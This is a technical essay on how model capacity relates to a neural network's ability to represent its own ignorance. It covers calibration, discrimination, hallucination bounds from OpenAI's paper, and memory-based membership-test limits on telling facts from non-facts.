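# Model Size and Self-Knowledge: Does Capacity Limit How Well a Neural Network Can Represent Its Own Ignorance?

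## What it means for a network to represent its own ignorance

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Some networks label photographs, while a language model (a network that learns from text to predict what comes next) can answer questions. A network returns an output even when training hasn't equipped it for the input, and a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one. A plausible false statement that a model presents as true is called a hallucination. Researchers disagree about whether a network can also hold information about where its knowledge stops, and whether that takes a large network.

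OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanies a research paper, argues that it can be easier for a small model to represent its limits. A model with no knowledge of Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The post lists among common misconceptions a version of the opposite intuition, that a small network uses all its capacity for the answers and has none left to record which ones to trust.

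The example is fair but easy, because total ignorance of a language creates a sharp boundary between what a model knows and what it doesn't. Most boundaries are less clear. A small English-language model has incomplete knowledge of medicine, geography and Roman history, so on most questions it is in the same position as the model that knows a little Māori. Both sides also leave "knowing its limits" undefined, and much of the dispute depends on what the phrase means.

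### Capacity and parameter count

Capacity is how much a network can store and compute. The usual measure is parameter count, which is loose but reasonable because the number of parameters affects how much a network can memorise, as Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues note in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021).

In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) define a network's memory budget for a set of facts as the bits of information it actually holds about them (formally, the mutual information between the trained parameters and the set). They give two reasons why this budget can be far smaller than the parameter count would allow. Training methods discourage pure memorisation, and facts without any pattern, such as phone numbers, compete for space with grammar and reasoning, which take precedence because they do more to reduce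 the training loss. A model with billions of parameters may therefore store little information about phone numbers.

The amount of computation a model uses to answer a question is also distinct from its number of parameters. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's post, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D.

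### Kinds of doubt

Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric if it comes from randomness in the thing predicted, which no model could remove. They call it epistemic if it comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model could supply. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two questions: will this coin land heads or tails, and does the Swahili word "kichwa" mean head or tail? Someone who knows no Swahili might put 50% on each answer in both cases, but a dictionary would settle the second question.

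A network that outputs one probability per answer does not, strictly speaking, represent ignorance as distinct from chance. For example, if a coin has an unknown bias and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the probability of heads is one half, the same as for a coin known to be fair. The problem is milder for factual questions. A person's birthday is not random, so nearly all the doubt about it is epistemic, and one number can represent it.

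A network can also be wrong because it is too small, or too simple in structure, to fit a pattern in its data. *Towards Principled Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Networks* (Harang and Rudd, 2018) gives the standard illustration, in which a curve would cleanly separate red points from blue ones but the classifier cannot draw a curved boundary. Kalai and colleagues give an example from language. A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", those two words are "out of", so the model must choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time over the pair. A richer class of model would help, but more text of the same kind would not.

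The literature has no settled name for the error that comes from a network's limited capacity. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call it model uncertainty and count it as epistemic. Harang and Rudd call it model capacity uncertainty. *Why Calibration Error is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty* (2021) calls it approximation uncertainty, a term Hüllermeier and Waegeman use only for uncertainty caused by too little data. "Capacity error" is a plainer label. Hüllermeier and Waegeman think one can safely neglect it in deep networks because they can express almost any function. That is plausible for a network that sorts photographs, but less so for a language model that has to hold millions of unrelated facts in limited memory.

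### Four meanings of self-knowledge

"The model knows what it doesn't know" can mean at least four things, and researchers do not always say which they have in mind.

Representing ignorance can mean being calibrated, so that the network's confidence matches how often it is right. If a network is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The confidence may be a number the model writes next to its answer or a probability read from the network. Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

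Representing ignorance can mean error discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

Representing ignorance can mean abstaining, or declining to answer. It can also mean that information about the network's ignorance exists somewhere inside it, whatever it outputs. Researchers look for this information by training a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict from the network's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) whether the answer is right.

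Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 quiz questions right if it answered them all. Four versions of it could behave as follows.

| Version | Behaviour | Calibrated | Discriminates | Abstains | Internal signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | States 60% on every answer | Yes | No | No | No |
| B | States 99% on every right answer, 95% on every wrong one | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | Declines every tenth question, states 100% on the rest | No | No | Yes | No |
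| D | States 100% on every answer, while a probe can tell right from wrong | No | No | No | Yes |

Only version B has two at once. The network computes its stated confidence from its activations, so if that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the activations must separate them too. Version D shows that the activations can do this even when the stated confidence does not.

Version B is also easier to repair than version A. A user who knows its pattern can read 99% as "right" and 95% as "wrong", and the relabelled numbers are perfectly calibrated. Relabelling version A's numbers doesn't help a user find its 40 mistakes. More generally, Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that any strictly increasing rescaling of confidence leaves the AUROC unchanged.

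Real models come close to these caricatures. Shen found that Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of questions correctly on a test of grade-school science, with decent calibration (an ECE of 0.068) but almost no discrimination (an AUROC of 0.509), which is roughly version A. Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme case similar to version C, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything and therefore never errs. For version D, *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models monitor themselves, reports that information that predicts a model's success is often present but doesn't change what the model does.

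Models with similar accuracy can abstain at very different rates. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The older model ranks higher if only right answers are counted, but it was right on about 24% of the questions it attempted, compared with about 46% for the newer model.

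### Three ways in which capacity could matter

The intuition about small models bundles together separate claims, which could be true or false independently.

One possible limit on a network's ability to represent its own ignorance is memory. To give someone's birthday, a network must store the date. To decline the same question about a stranger, it needs a way to distinguish the stranger from the people whose birthdays it has stored, which also takes memory. Guo and Li treat this as a membership test, in which the network must give high confidence to a small set of true statements among a vast number of plausible ones. They argue that when memory is limited, the most efficient strategy, even with perfect training data, is to recall the facts and give some falsehoods the same confidence. The argument covers only facts that follow no pattern, so it does not apply to arithmetic, for example.

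A network may also have to do most of the computation for an answer before anything in it can indicate whether the answer will be right. If multiplying two long numbers takes all of the network's layers (its successive stages of computation), none remain to check the product, let alone to predict beforehand that it will be wrong. However, recognising a bad answer is often easier than producing a good one. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its rate of confusing valid and invalid statements when used as a classifier. But their result concerns judging a finished statement, which is a different task from predicting one's own success before starting.

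A network can be well calibrated on average and still be badly overconfident in rare cases. For example, a model might answer 1,000 questions, of which 980 are ordinary and 20 concern an obscure subject, and get 90% of the ordinary ones and 10% of the obscure ones right. If it states 88.4% confidence on every question, it is perfectly calibrated over the whole set but 78 points overconfident on the obscure subject. To do better, it must recognise the obscure questions as a kind it gets wrong. That is a pattern like any other, and a small network may be unable to fit it, so capacity error can affect a network's confidence as well as its answers. This model fails a stricter standard called multicalibration, which requires calibration within many overlapping groups of inputs as well as on average.

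### Why a correlation with size settles none of them

Larger language models are often better calibrated, but this need not reflect greater self-knowledge. Shen tested eleven instruction-tuned models (trained first to predict text, then to follow instructions) with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In the Qwen2.5 family, expected calibration error (ECE) on the science questions fell from 0.497 in the smallest model to 0.023 in the largest, while accuracy rose from 33.7% to 91.8%. Median stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100% for every model on every test. Shen's explanation is that accuracy rose towards a level of confidence that hardly changed.

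Assigning 90% confidence to every answer from every model would give an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.56 for the smallest Qwen model and 0.02 for the largest. These values are close to the models' actual ECEs, even though assigning the same confidence to every answer requires no self-knowledge.

Constant confidence cannot explain all of these results, because it would have kept AUROC at 0.5, and discrimination in the same family rose from an AUROC of 0.522 to 0.655. But Liu and colleagues point out that AUROC also depends on accuracy, so some researchers prefer metacognitive efficiency, which measures how informative a model's confidence is about its correctness after allowing for how accurate it is.

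Discrimination does not always rise with size either. In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) compared five models, from the 3-billion-parameter Ministral to GPT-4.1, using confidence scores derived from the models' probabilities. GPT-4.1 was nearly twice as accurate as Ministral. Its best AUROC was lower than Ministral's on MMLU, a set of academic questions (0.62 against 0.72), but higher on TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions (0.71 against 0.62). The paper calls this score "calibration", although it measures discrimination. The researchers also took the best of nine scoring methods for each model and drew the models from different families, so the result is weak evidence that size makes no difference. It is better evidence that a more accurate model does not always discriminate better.

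Training also makes the effect of size harder to isolate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five frontier models on prediction-market questions and found a threefold spread in calibration among models of similar accuracy. Liu and colleagues find a fairly consistent association between size and self-monitoring across the literature, but it rests on few data points. These come mostly from models below 9 billion parameters and proprietary models of undisclosed size, tested on tasks that do not overlap.

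Even a clean correlation would not separate the three claims, because a larger network usually has more memory, does more computation per answer and can recognise finer patterns. Separating them requires experiments that change one of these and hold the others constant. If memory is the bottleneck, giving a small model a database to look things up in should help, as Guo and Li expect. If computation is the bottleneck, letting the model take more steps before answering should help, even without added parameters. If the problem is in rare cases, average calibration may be good at every size while the error within small groups shrinks only as the network grows.

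## Why overall calibration needs little capacity

OpenAI's post supports its claim about small models with one sentence of theory, that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. The accompanying research paper contains the argument for this, though it is mainly about why a language model would produce falsehoods even if its training text contained none. The answer depends on calibration, and the argument also shows how little capacity a network needs to be calibrated and where capacity does matter.

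### From writing statements to judging them

The OpenAI paper is about base models, which are language models trained only to predict text. It starts with a finite set of plausible statements, divided into valid ones (V), which include "I don't know", and errors (E). The training text contains only valid statements, with frequencies p. The trained model produces statements with frequencies p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to statements in E.

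The researchers then define a classification problem called Is-It-Valid. A classifier has to label statements as valid or as errors. Half of the statements come from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random from E. Any language model can do this job, because it assigns every statement a probability. If the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the label is "valid", and otherwise it is "error". The share of wrong labels is err_iiv. Corollary 1 of the paper, which holds for any base model, is

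err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when errors far outnumber valid statements, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. Let A be the set of statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Then δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, the gap between how often statements from A appear in the model's output and how often they appear in the training text.

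The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. An error that the classifier wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces that error with probability above 1/|E|. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The other kind of mistake is rejecting a valid statement. Suppose the rejected valid statements make up 70% of the training text. If δ is zero, 70% of the model's output must also be low-probability statements, meaning those it gives a probability of at most 1/|E|. The valid ones among them can make up at most |V|/|E| of its output, so the rest of that 70% must be errors.

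For example, suppose the training text gives the birthdays of 100 people equally often, and a model has learned 30 of them. It produces each of those 30 statements with probability 1/100, as the text does, and spreads the other 70% of its output evenly over all 365 dates for the remaining 70 people. Each guess has probability 1/36,500, just below the threshold of 1/36,400. The classifier accepts the 30 known birthdays and rejects everything else, including 70 true statements, so err_iiv is 35%. δ is zero, because the model and the text both produce the 30 known statements 30% of the time. The corollary gives an error rate of at least 69.7%, and the actual rate is 69.8%.

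### Zero miscalibration without knowledge

The paper points out that a model can achieve δ = 0 without any knowledge of the language by giving every plausible statement the same probability, 1/|X|, where X is the set of all such statements. X is larger than E, so no statement reaches the threshold of 1/|E| and the set A is empty. An empty set has probability zero under both the model and the training text, so δ is zero. In the birthday example, such a model would be wrong 99.7% of the time.

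Training also tends to make δ small, for a reason that requires very little of the network. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Adam Kalai, write out the calculation. Multiply the probability of every statement in A by 1 + α and rescale so that all the probabilities still sum to one. The loss changes by

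log(1 + α·p̂(A)) − p(A)·log(1 + α)

The slope of this expression at α = 0 is p̂(A) − p(A), whose size is δ. If a model produces its favoured statements 60% of the time and the text contains them 50% of the time, lowering all their probabilities together reduces the loss. A model at a minimum of the loss therefore has δ = 0, if its class can approximate this rescaling. The adjustment has one parameter, α, and doesn't require the model to learn anything about any particular statement.

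This is calibration at one threshold. Expected calibration error (ECE) covers all levels of confidence, but more levels need only a few more adjustments of the same sort. Kalai and Vempala (2024) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that simple corrections after training can calibrate any predictor and also improve its cross-entropy. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which both papers reproduce, fit the theory. The base model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it less so.

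δ also differs from calibration in the everyday sense, because it compares a model's output with its training text and not its confidence with its accuracy. The OpenAI paper describes a system made of a question-answer database and a calculator, which answers a fixed list of questions and well-formed sums and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never errs, so complete confidence in its answers would be justified. Its δ is nevertheless large, because it declines far more often than ordinary text does. The corollary does not imply that honest confidence causes hallucination. It implies that a model which imitates text faithfully will make claims as often as people do, including about things it has not learned.

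Calibrating stated confidence can take just as little capacity. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly and reports 30% confidence every time. Like version A of the quiz model, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A user who accepts only answers with more than 50% confidence rejects all 30 right answers, while one who accepts anything above 20% also accepts all 70 wrong ones. The model needs to store only one number to do this, because its reported confidence doesn't depend on the question.

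Kalai and Vempala make the same point with a weather forecaster who announces the annual average chance of rain every day and is "trivially calibrated". The later *Nature* version of the OpenAI paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives the more extreme example of a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence, and so has no calibration error. Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote all three papers, called calibration "a weak form of accuracy" in a talk about the OpenAI work.

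The saving in computation is clearest when the right answer is hard to compute. One of the paper's examples is a request to decrypt a message. If every possible message is equally likely, a model that cannot break the cipher can still be calibrated by giving each one the same probability.

### What the Māori example establishes

In OpenAI's Māori example, a model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in the language. This rule takes little capacity to represent, because the model only has to recognise Māori, and it never loses a right answer by declining. A model that could answer 30 of 100 Māori questions has no equally good rule. It would lose 30 right answers by declining them all, or give 70 wrong ones by attempting them all. To do better, it needs information about individual questions, so partial knowledge of a recognisable subject takes more capacity to represent than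 total ignorance of it.

However, the Māori example varies how much a model knows, not how large it is. A large model trained on no Māori could use the same simple rule as the small one, while a small model trained mostly on Māori would have to judge each question separately. A model also doesn't automatically say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

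The post follows this example immediately with the claim that calibration needs little capacity, but that claim doesn't explain the difference between the two models. The model with partial knowledge can also be calibrated with little capacity, by reporting 30% confidence on every Māori question. It would need more capacity to tell which 30 answers are right.

### Where capacity enters the theory

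The OpenAI paper deals with capacity under the heading "poor models". A model can be poor because no setting of its parameters would express the right distinction, or because a good setting exists but the trained model doesn't have it. Only the inability to express the distinction is a limit of capacity. To measure it, the researchers consider every classifier that one could build from a class of models, using any parameters and any probability threshold. They call this family G, and write opt(G) for the lowest Is-It-Valid error rate that any member achieves. Since no model in the class can do better than that,

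err ≥ 2·opt(G) − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ

Here c stands for a prompt, and the ratio compares the largest number of valid responses to any prompt with the smallest number of wrong ones. For multiple-choice questions with C options, exactly one right answer and no option to abstain, the researchers prove a simpler bound without the correction terms:

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt(G)

Their example is a trigram model, which uses only the words "out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". It must therefore give "her mind" the same probability after the sentence about "She" as after the one about "He". A classifier built from it has to accept "her mind" in both sentences or reject it in both, so it is right about one and wrong about the other. The same is true of "his mind", so opt(G) is 1/2. With two options, the bound gives an error rate of at least 2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one half.

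This model can still be perfectly calibrated. If it gives each ending a probability of 50%, it is right 50% of the time. Its limited capacity makes it inaccurate and unable to tell its right completions from its wrong ones, but doesn't make it miscalibrated. Kalai and Vempala remark that trigram models are naturally calibrated at the level of single words.

A model of this type would need a context of eight words to include "She" or "He". With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 100 million possible two-word contexts and 10³² eight-word ones, so the data these models need grows exponentially with context length. A different kind of network could pick out the pronoun without a separate entry for every context, so the important factor is what a class of models can express. Another of the paper's examples of a poor model is DeepSeek-V3, which miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". It receives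 the word as chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K), not letters.

If a larger class of models can do everything a smaller one can, its opt(G) is either lower or the same. This is how the theory supports the intuition that small models err because they are small. But the theory includes no estimate of opt(G) for any modern network, so the bound can't be used to predict how much a tenfold increase in parameters would help.

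False references to books and articles may be a practical example of errors caused by a model's limitations. Authors publicise their work, so most titles appear many times in the training text and a model has many opportunities to learn them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor representation could be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Kalai and Vempala had earlier named limited capacity as a possible cause, since titles take up capacity that the network also needs for other information.

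### Errors that remain at any size

Other errors do not depend on the class of models. Kalai and Vempala study arbitrary facts, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, which a model cannot infer from patterns in its training text. They prove that a calibrated model's hallucination rate on such facts is at least close to the share of them that occur exactly once in that text.

The result depends on an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing. If one in five birthday mentions in a large sample is the only mention of that birthday, roughly one in five further mentions will be of a birthday not in the sample. A calibrated model states unfamiliar birthdays about as often as the text would, but it can only guess the dates. The number of facts that occur once indicates how much the text leaves out. A model need not get those facts wrong, and it may memorise them all.

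The OpenAI paper extends the result to models that respond to prompts and can abstain. With a probability of at least 99%, any training algorithm produces a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and sr (the singleton rate) is the fraction of them whose question occurs exactly once with an answer. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time on birthdays. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula. The proof explains why: the training text carries no information about the missing dates, so one can imagine that chance picks them only after training has finished. No network, however large, can learn a date that has yet to be picked.

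A model can make these unavoidable errors and still have excellent self-knowledge. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes an algorithm that comes close to the lowest possible error rate. It memorises every answer in the training text. For any other question, it abstains at the rate found in that text and otherwise picks an answer at random. It has no miscalibration at any threshold. When it answers a question about a birthday, it gives a memorised date all of the probability and a guessed one 1/365, so its probabilities distinguish almost perfectly between answers to trust and answers to doubt. It makes errors because it imitates text in which people usually state a date. A small network, however, may be unable to store every answer it has seen.

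Giving up calibration would not necessarily prevent these errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, any model that produces statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, even if it is badly calibrated.

### Cheap calibration and informative doubt

The terms of Corollary 1 do not distinguish a model that recognises its own gaps from one that does not. For example, the model described earlier has learned 30 of 100 birthdays and guesses evenly on the rest. The theory's constant-confidence model instead picks one date for each of the 100 people and is right in 30 cases. It gives every date it picks a 30% chance and spreads the other 70% over the remaining 364 dates.

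| | Recognises the 30 it knows | Gives 30% to every favourite |
|---|---|---|
| δ | 0 | 0 |
| err_iiv | 35.0% | 35.1% |
| Lower bound on err | 69.7% | 69.9% |
| Actual err | 69.8% | 90.9% |
| AUROC of confidence in its top answer | almost 1 | 0.5 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated and do almost equally well at Is-It-Valid, but only one has information about which of its answers are right. That information also reduces its errors, because it never replaces a date it has learned with a guess. To match it, the other model would have to store, for each of the 100 people, whether the date it rates most likely was learned or guessed. The OpenAI researchers do not calculate how much capacity that would take, which is the question Guo and Li's theorem about memory addresses.

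## The memory cost of telling known facts from unknown ones

Suppose a network has learned the birthdays of 30 people out of 100 and must also record which 30 they are. There are about 2.9 × 10²⁵ ways to choose 30 people from 100, so identifying them takes about 85 bits, or 2.8 bits per known birthday. Storing each birthday takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. Recording which birthdays are known therefore adds about a third to the memory needed to store them.

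In practice, users can ask about far more than 100 people. If the same 30 are among a million, recording exactly who they are takes about 16 bits per person, almost twice as many as a date takes. The number of bits per person rises with the number of strangers, and it levels off only if the network is allowed to misclassify a few strangers as known.

### Membership tests and Bloom filters

Guo and Li compare a language model to a membership test, which stores a set of items and later checks whether a given item is in it. For a language model, the items are statements and the result is a score between 0 and 1.

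The best-known membership test that tolerates mistakes is the Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom published in 1970. It is a row of bits, all initially 0. To store a name, the filter applies several hash functions, say seven, which are fixed formulas that each turn any text into an effectively random position in the row. It then sets the bits at those seven positions to 1. To check a name, it computes the seven positions again and accepts the name if all seven bits are 1. A stored name always passes, but a name that was never stored can also pass if other names have already set all seven of its bits to 1. If half the bits in the row are 1, the probability of this is 1/2⁷, or about 0.8%.

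The filter does not store the names themselves, so its size does not depend on how long they are or how many other names exist. The tradeoff is that it accepts some names that were never added and cannot distinguish them from those that were.

A counting argument gives the minimum size of such a filter. Suppose the filter accepts a fraction ε of all possible names, whatever its memory contains. Any given memory state then accepts all of n randomly chosen names with probability εⁿ. The filter therefore needs at least about 1/εⁿ states to have a suitable one for every set of n names, which requires about n·log₂(1/ε) bits of memory. A false-positive rate of 1% requires at least 6.6 bits per name, and each halving of the rate adds one bit. A Bloom filter with the best settings uses about 44% more than this minimum.

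### From filters to confidence scores

A filter outputs yes or no, while a language model can express degrees of confidence. That might seem to offer a way out, since a model that is short of memory could give a middling score to anything doubtful. Guo and Li's theorem covers this case too. Let μ_K be the distribution of the scores that a model gives to facts, and μ_N the distribution of the scores it gives to non-facts. If facts are a tiny share of all plausible statements, storing n of them takes at least about

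n · KL(μ_K‖μ_N) bits

and some membership test comes arbitrarily close to this minimum. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log₂(μ_K(x)/μ_N(x)) over the scores x that facts receive. It is zero if facts and non-facts have the same scores, and it grows as the scores of facts become rarer among non-facts. The counting argument for filters explains why it appears here. The chance that n random statements would all get fact-like scores by luck is about 2 to the power of −n·KL, and the memory has to make up for that improbability.

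For yes-or-no answers, the theorem gives an explicit price. A model that accepts a share α of facts and a share β of non-facts needs at least

α·log₂(α/β) + (1 − α)·log₂((1 − α)/(1 − β))

bits per fact. If α is 1, this is the filter bound, log₂(1/β). Forgetting saves memory: a model that accepts 90% of facts and 1% of non-facts needs 5.5 bits per fact instead of 6.6. But a false-positive rate of exactly zero would take unlimited memory as the number of plausible statements grows, unless the model rejects everything.

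Guo and Li point out that the same bound applies however the model arrives at its decision, because a threshold on a stated probability, a raw word probability or the result of several verification steps always produces a yes-or-no test.

### The best use of two bits

The best scores for a model to give depend on how one measures errors. Guo and Li use log-loss, the standard training loss for probability estimates. The loss is −ln x for a fact with score x and −ln(1 − x) for a non-fact. Scoring a false statement 0.99 gives a loss of 4.6, compared with 0.7 for a score of 0.5, so one might expect a model with little memory to avoid extreme scores.

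The researchers prove that, in the unique optimum, all facts get a single high score, x*, a fraction q* of non-facts gets exactly the same score, and all other non-facts get 0. This takes log₂(1/q*) bits of memory per fact, so q* is 25% with two bits per fact and about 0.1% with ten. Weighting one kind of error more heavily changes x*, but q* depends only on the memory per fact.

For example, suppose users ask about facts and non-facts equally often, and the model has two bits per fact. Out of 200 queries, the 100 facts get the score x*, and so do 25 of the 100 non-facts. The loss is lowest when x* equals the share of these 125 statements that are true, which is 0.8. The model is then perfectly calibrated, because 80% of the statements with a score of 0.8 are true and every statement with a score of 0 is false. But no threshold can separate the 25 false statements from the 100 true ones.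 The shortage of memory lowers the AUROC from 1 to 0.875 but does not affect calibration, as one would expect if calibration needs little knowledge.

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* that calibration limits how many non-facts can get a high score. If facts and non-facts are equally common, a perfectly calibrated model can give a score of 0.8 or more to at most 25% of non-facts. The model with two bits per fact is exactly at this limit.

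The model's calibration also depends on the mix of queries. If 1% of the queries concern facts, only 3.9% of the statements it scores at 0.8 are true. Lowering that score to 0.039 would restore calibration, but the model would be no better at telling true statements from false ones. If one query in 1,000 concerned a fact, a model that recalls every fact would need about 12 bits per fact for a score of 0.8 to be calibrated.

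The result depends heavily on log-loss. With the same two bits per fact, a model could instead recall 29% of the facts and accept only 0.1% of non-facts. The comparison below uses the formulas above and again assumes equal numbers of facts and non-facts.

| | Recalls every fact | Forgets most facts |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with the high score | 100% | 29% |
| Non-facts with the high score | 25% | 0.1% |
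| High score | 0.80 | 0.997 |
| Score of everything else | 0 | 0.42 |
| Average log-loss | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.64 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. The forgetful one has nearly twice the loss because it is unsure about most statements. However, its high-scoring statements are wrong only about one time in 290, compared with one time in five for the other model, so for many purposes it is better. The theorem therefore explains why training to minimise log-loss would lead a model with little memory to state falsehoods confidently, but it doesn't show that every such model must do so at the same rate.

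A user also cannot turn the first model into the second by raising the threshold, because the first model's false statements have the same score as its true ones. Developers therefore have to choose between recall and caution during training.

### What it costs to doubt a stranger

The same formula gives the memory needed to decline a question about a stranger's birthday, an example that Guo and Li do not work out. Suppose a model has to store birthdays for many people whose names follow no pattern. The smallest store that returns the right date for each known person takes 8.5 bits per person. It contains no list of names, so it also returns an arbitrary date for anyone else.

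In the theorem's terms, the plausible statements are pairs of a name and a date. For every stranger, this store accepts one of the 365 possible dates, so ε is 1/365 and the store needs log₂ 365, or 8.5, bits per birthday. To give a date for only 1% of strangers, the model can accept only one pair in 36,500, which takes 15.2 bits per birthday. The date takes 8.5 of these bits, and rejecting strangers takes the other 6.6. With the same memory, a model that declines to answer for 99% of strangers can store only 56% as many birthdays as one that always answers.

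This is close to the worst case, because the model knows only one small fact about each person. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of imaginary people with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. Based on the number of options for each attribute, a biography contains about 48 bits. The model needs only one mark per person to cover the whole biography, so rejecting 99% of strangers would add only about 14% to the memory needed. This saving disappears if the model knows different facts about different people, such as only the birthday of one and only the employer of another, because it then needs marks for individual facts.

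Training on text may already teach a model part of what it needs to tell known facts from unknown ones. Allen-Zhu and Li count the information about which names occur separately from the information about each person's attributes. For 100,000 people whose names are drawn from 160 million possible names, the names take about 12 bits per person. A model that predicts text can reduce its loss by learning which names occur, which may help explain why researchers have found internal signals for familiar names.

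The memory a model needs to tell known facts from unknown ones is proportional to the number of facts it knows. A model that knows nothing about a subject needs no such memory for it, which fits OpenAI's Māori example. But a model with ten times as much memory that stores ten times as many facts has the same number of bits per fact, and so the same q*. On this theory, a larger model distinguishes facts from non-facts better only if it has more memory per fact.

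### How close trained networks come to the bound

Guo and Li tested the theorem on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They drew 15,145 random strings of 15 letters to serve as the facts, then trained three two-layer transformers to estimate the probability that a string was a fact. Each training step used all the facts and an equal number of new random strings, labeled as facts or non-facts. The networks had 8,767, 15,145 and 33,085 parameters, or about 0.6, 1 and 2.2 per fact. Storing the set of facts exactly would take about 58 bits per string, more than even the largest network could hold in its 16-bit parameters.

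The scores had roughly the shape that the theorem predicts. Most non-facts scored near 0, but some scored as high as facts. The divergence between the two distributions was about 12% above the minimum for the losses that the networks reached. Giving the facts a low weight in the loss spread out the scores of both facts and non-facts and made the match with the theorem worse.

The informative result is that ordinary training came so close to the minimum. No network could have been below it, because it is by definition the smallest divergence compatible with the network's losses. The researchers calculated the number of bits from the output scores and did not measure the information in the parameters directly.

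The second experiment used LoRA to train Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, to recognise 10,000 facts. LoRA freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small number of added ones, in this case 104,448 or 208,896. The facts were random 13-digit numbers in some runs and real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, in others. Over twelve runs, the divergence was 14–22% above the minimum. Pretraining made the model learn faster but did not noticeably improve the trade-off between memory and error.

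The added LoRA parameters held far less than they could have. The larger LoRA version stored 0.17 bits per parameter and the smaller one 0.27, compared with about 2 for the networks trained from scratch. In one ISBN run, the model held about 3.4 bits per fact, but at 2 bits per parameter it could have held more than 40. Even the best use of 3.4 bits would give 9% of non-facts the same score as a fact. Parameter count was therefore a poor guide to the memory budget, even though the task was the same and the researchers trained the model specifically for it.

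The ISBN runs are a weaker test of real knowledge than they may appear. The last digit of an ISBN is a check digit calculated from the other twelve, so a model that had learned the formula could reject nine out of ten random numbers without memorising any. The researchers gave every non-fact a valid check digit and a real four-digit prefix, which removed most of the help patterns could give. A non-fact could still be the number of a real book that was not among the 10,000.

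### How many bits a parameter holds

Researchers have measured the storage capacity of language models in several ways. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on their imaginary biographies and calculated the fewest bits a model must store to recall the facts as accurately as it does. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained transformers on random sequences and measured how much the trained model helped compress them. Random sequences contain no patterns, so any compression must come from memory. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same approach to a task with random labels.

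| Study | What the model stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, each fact seen 100 times | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 to 0.83 |

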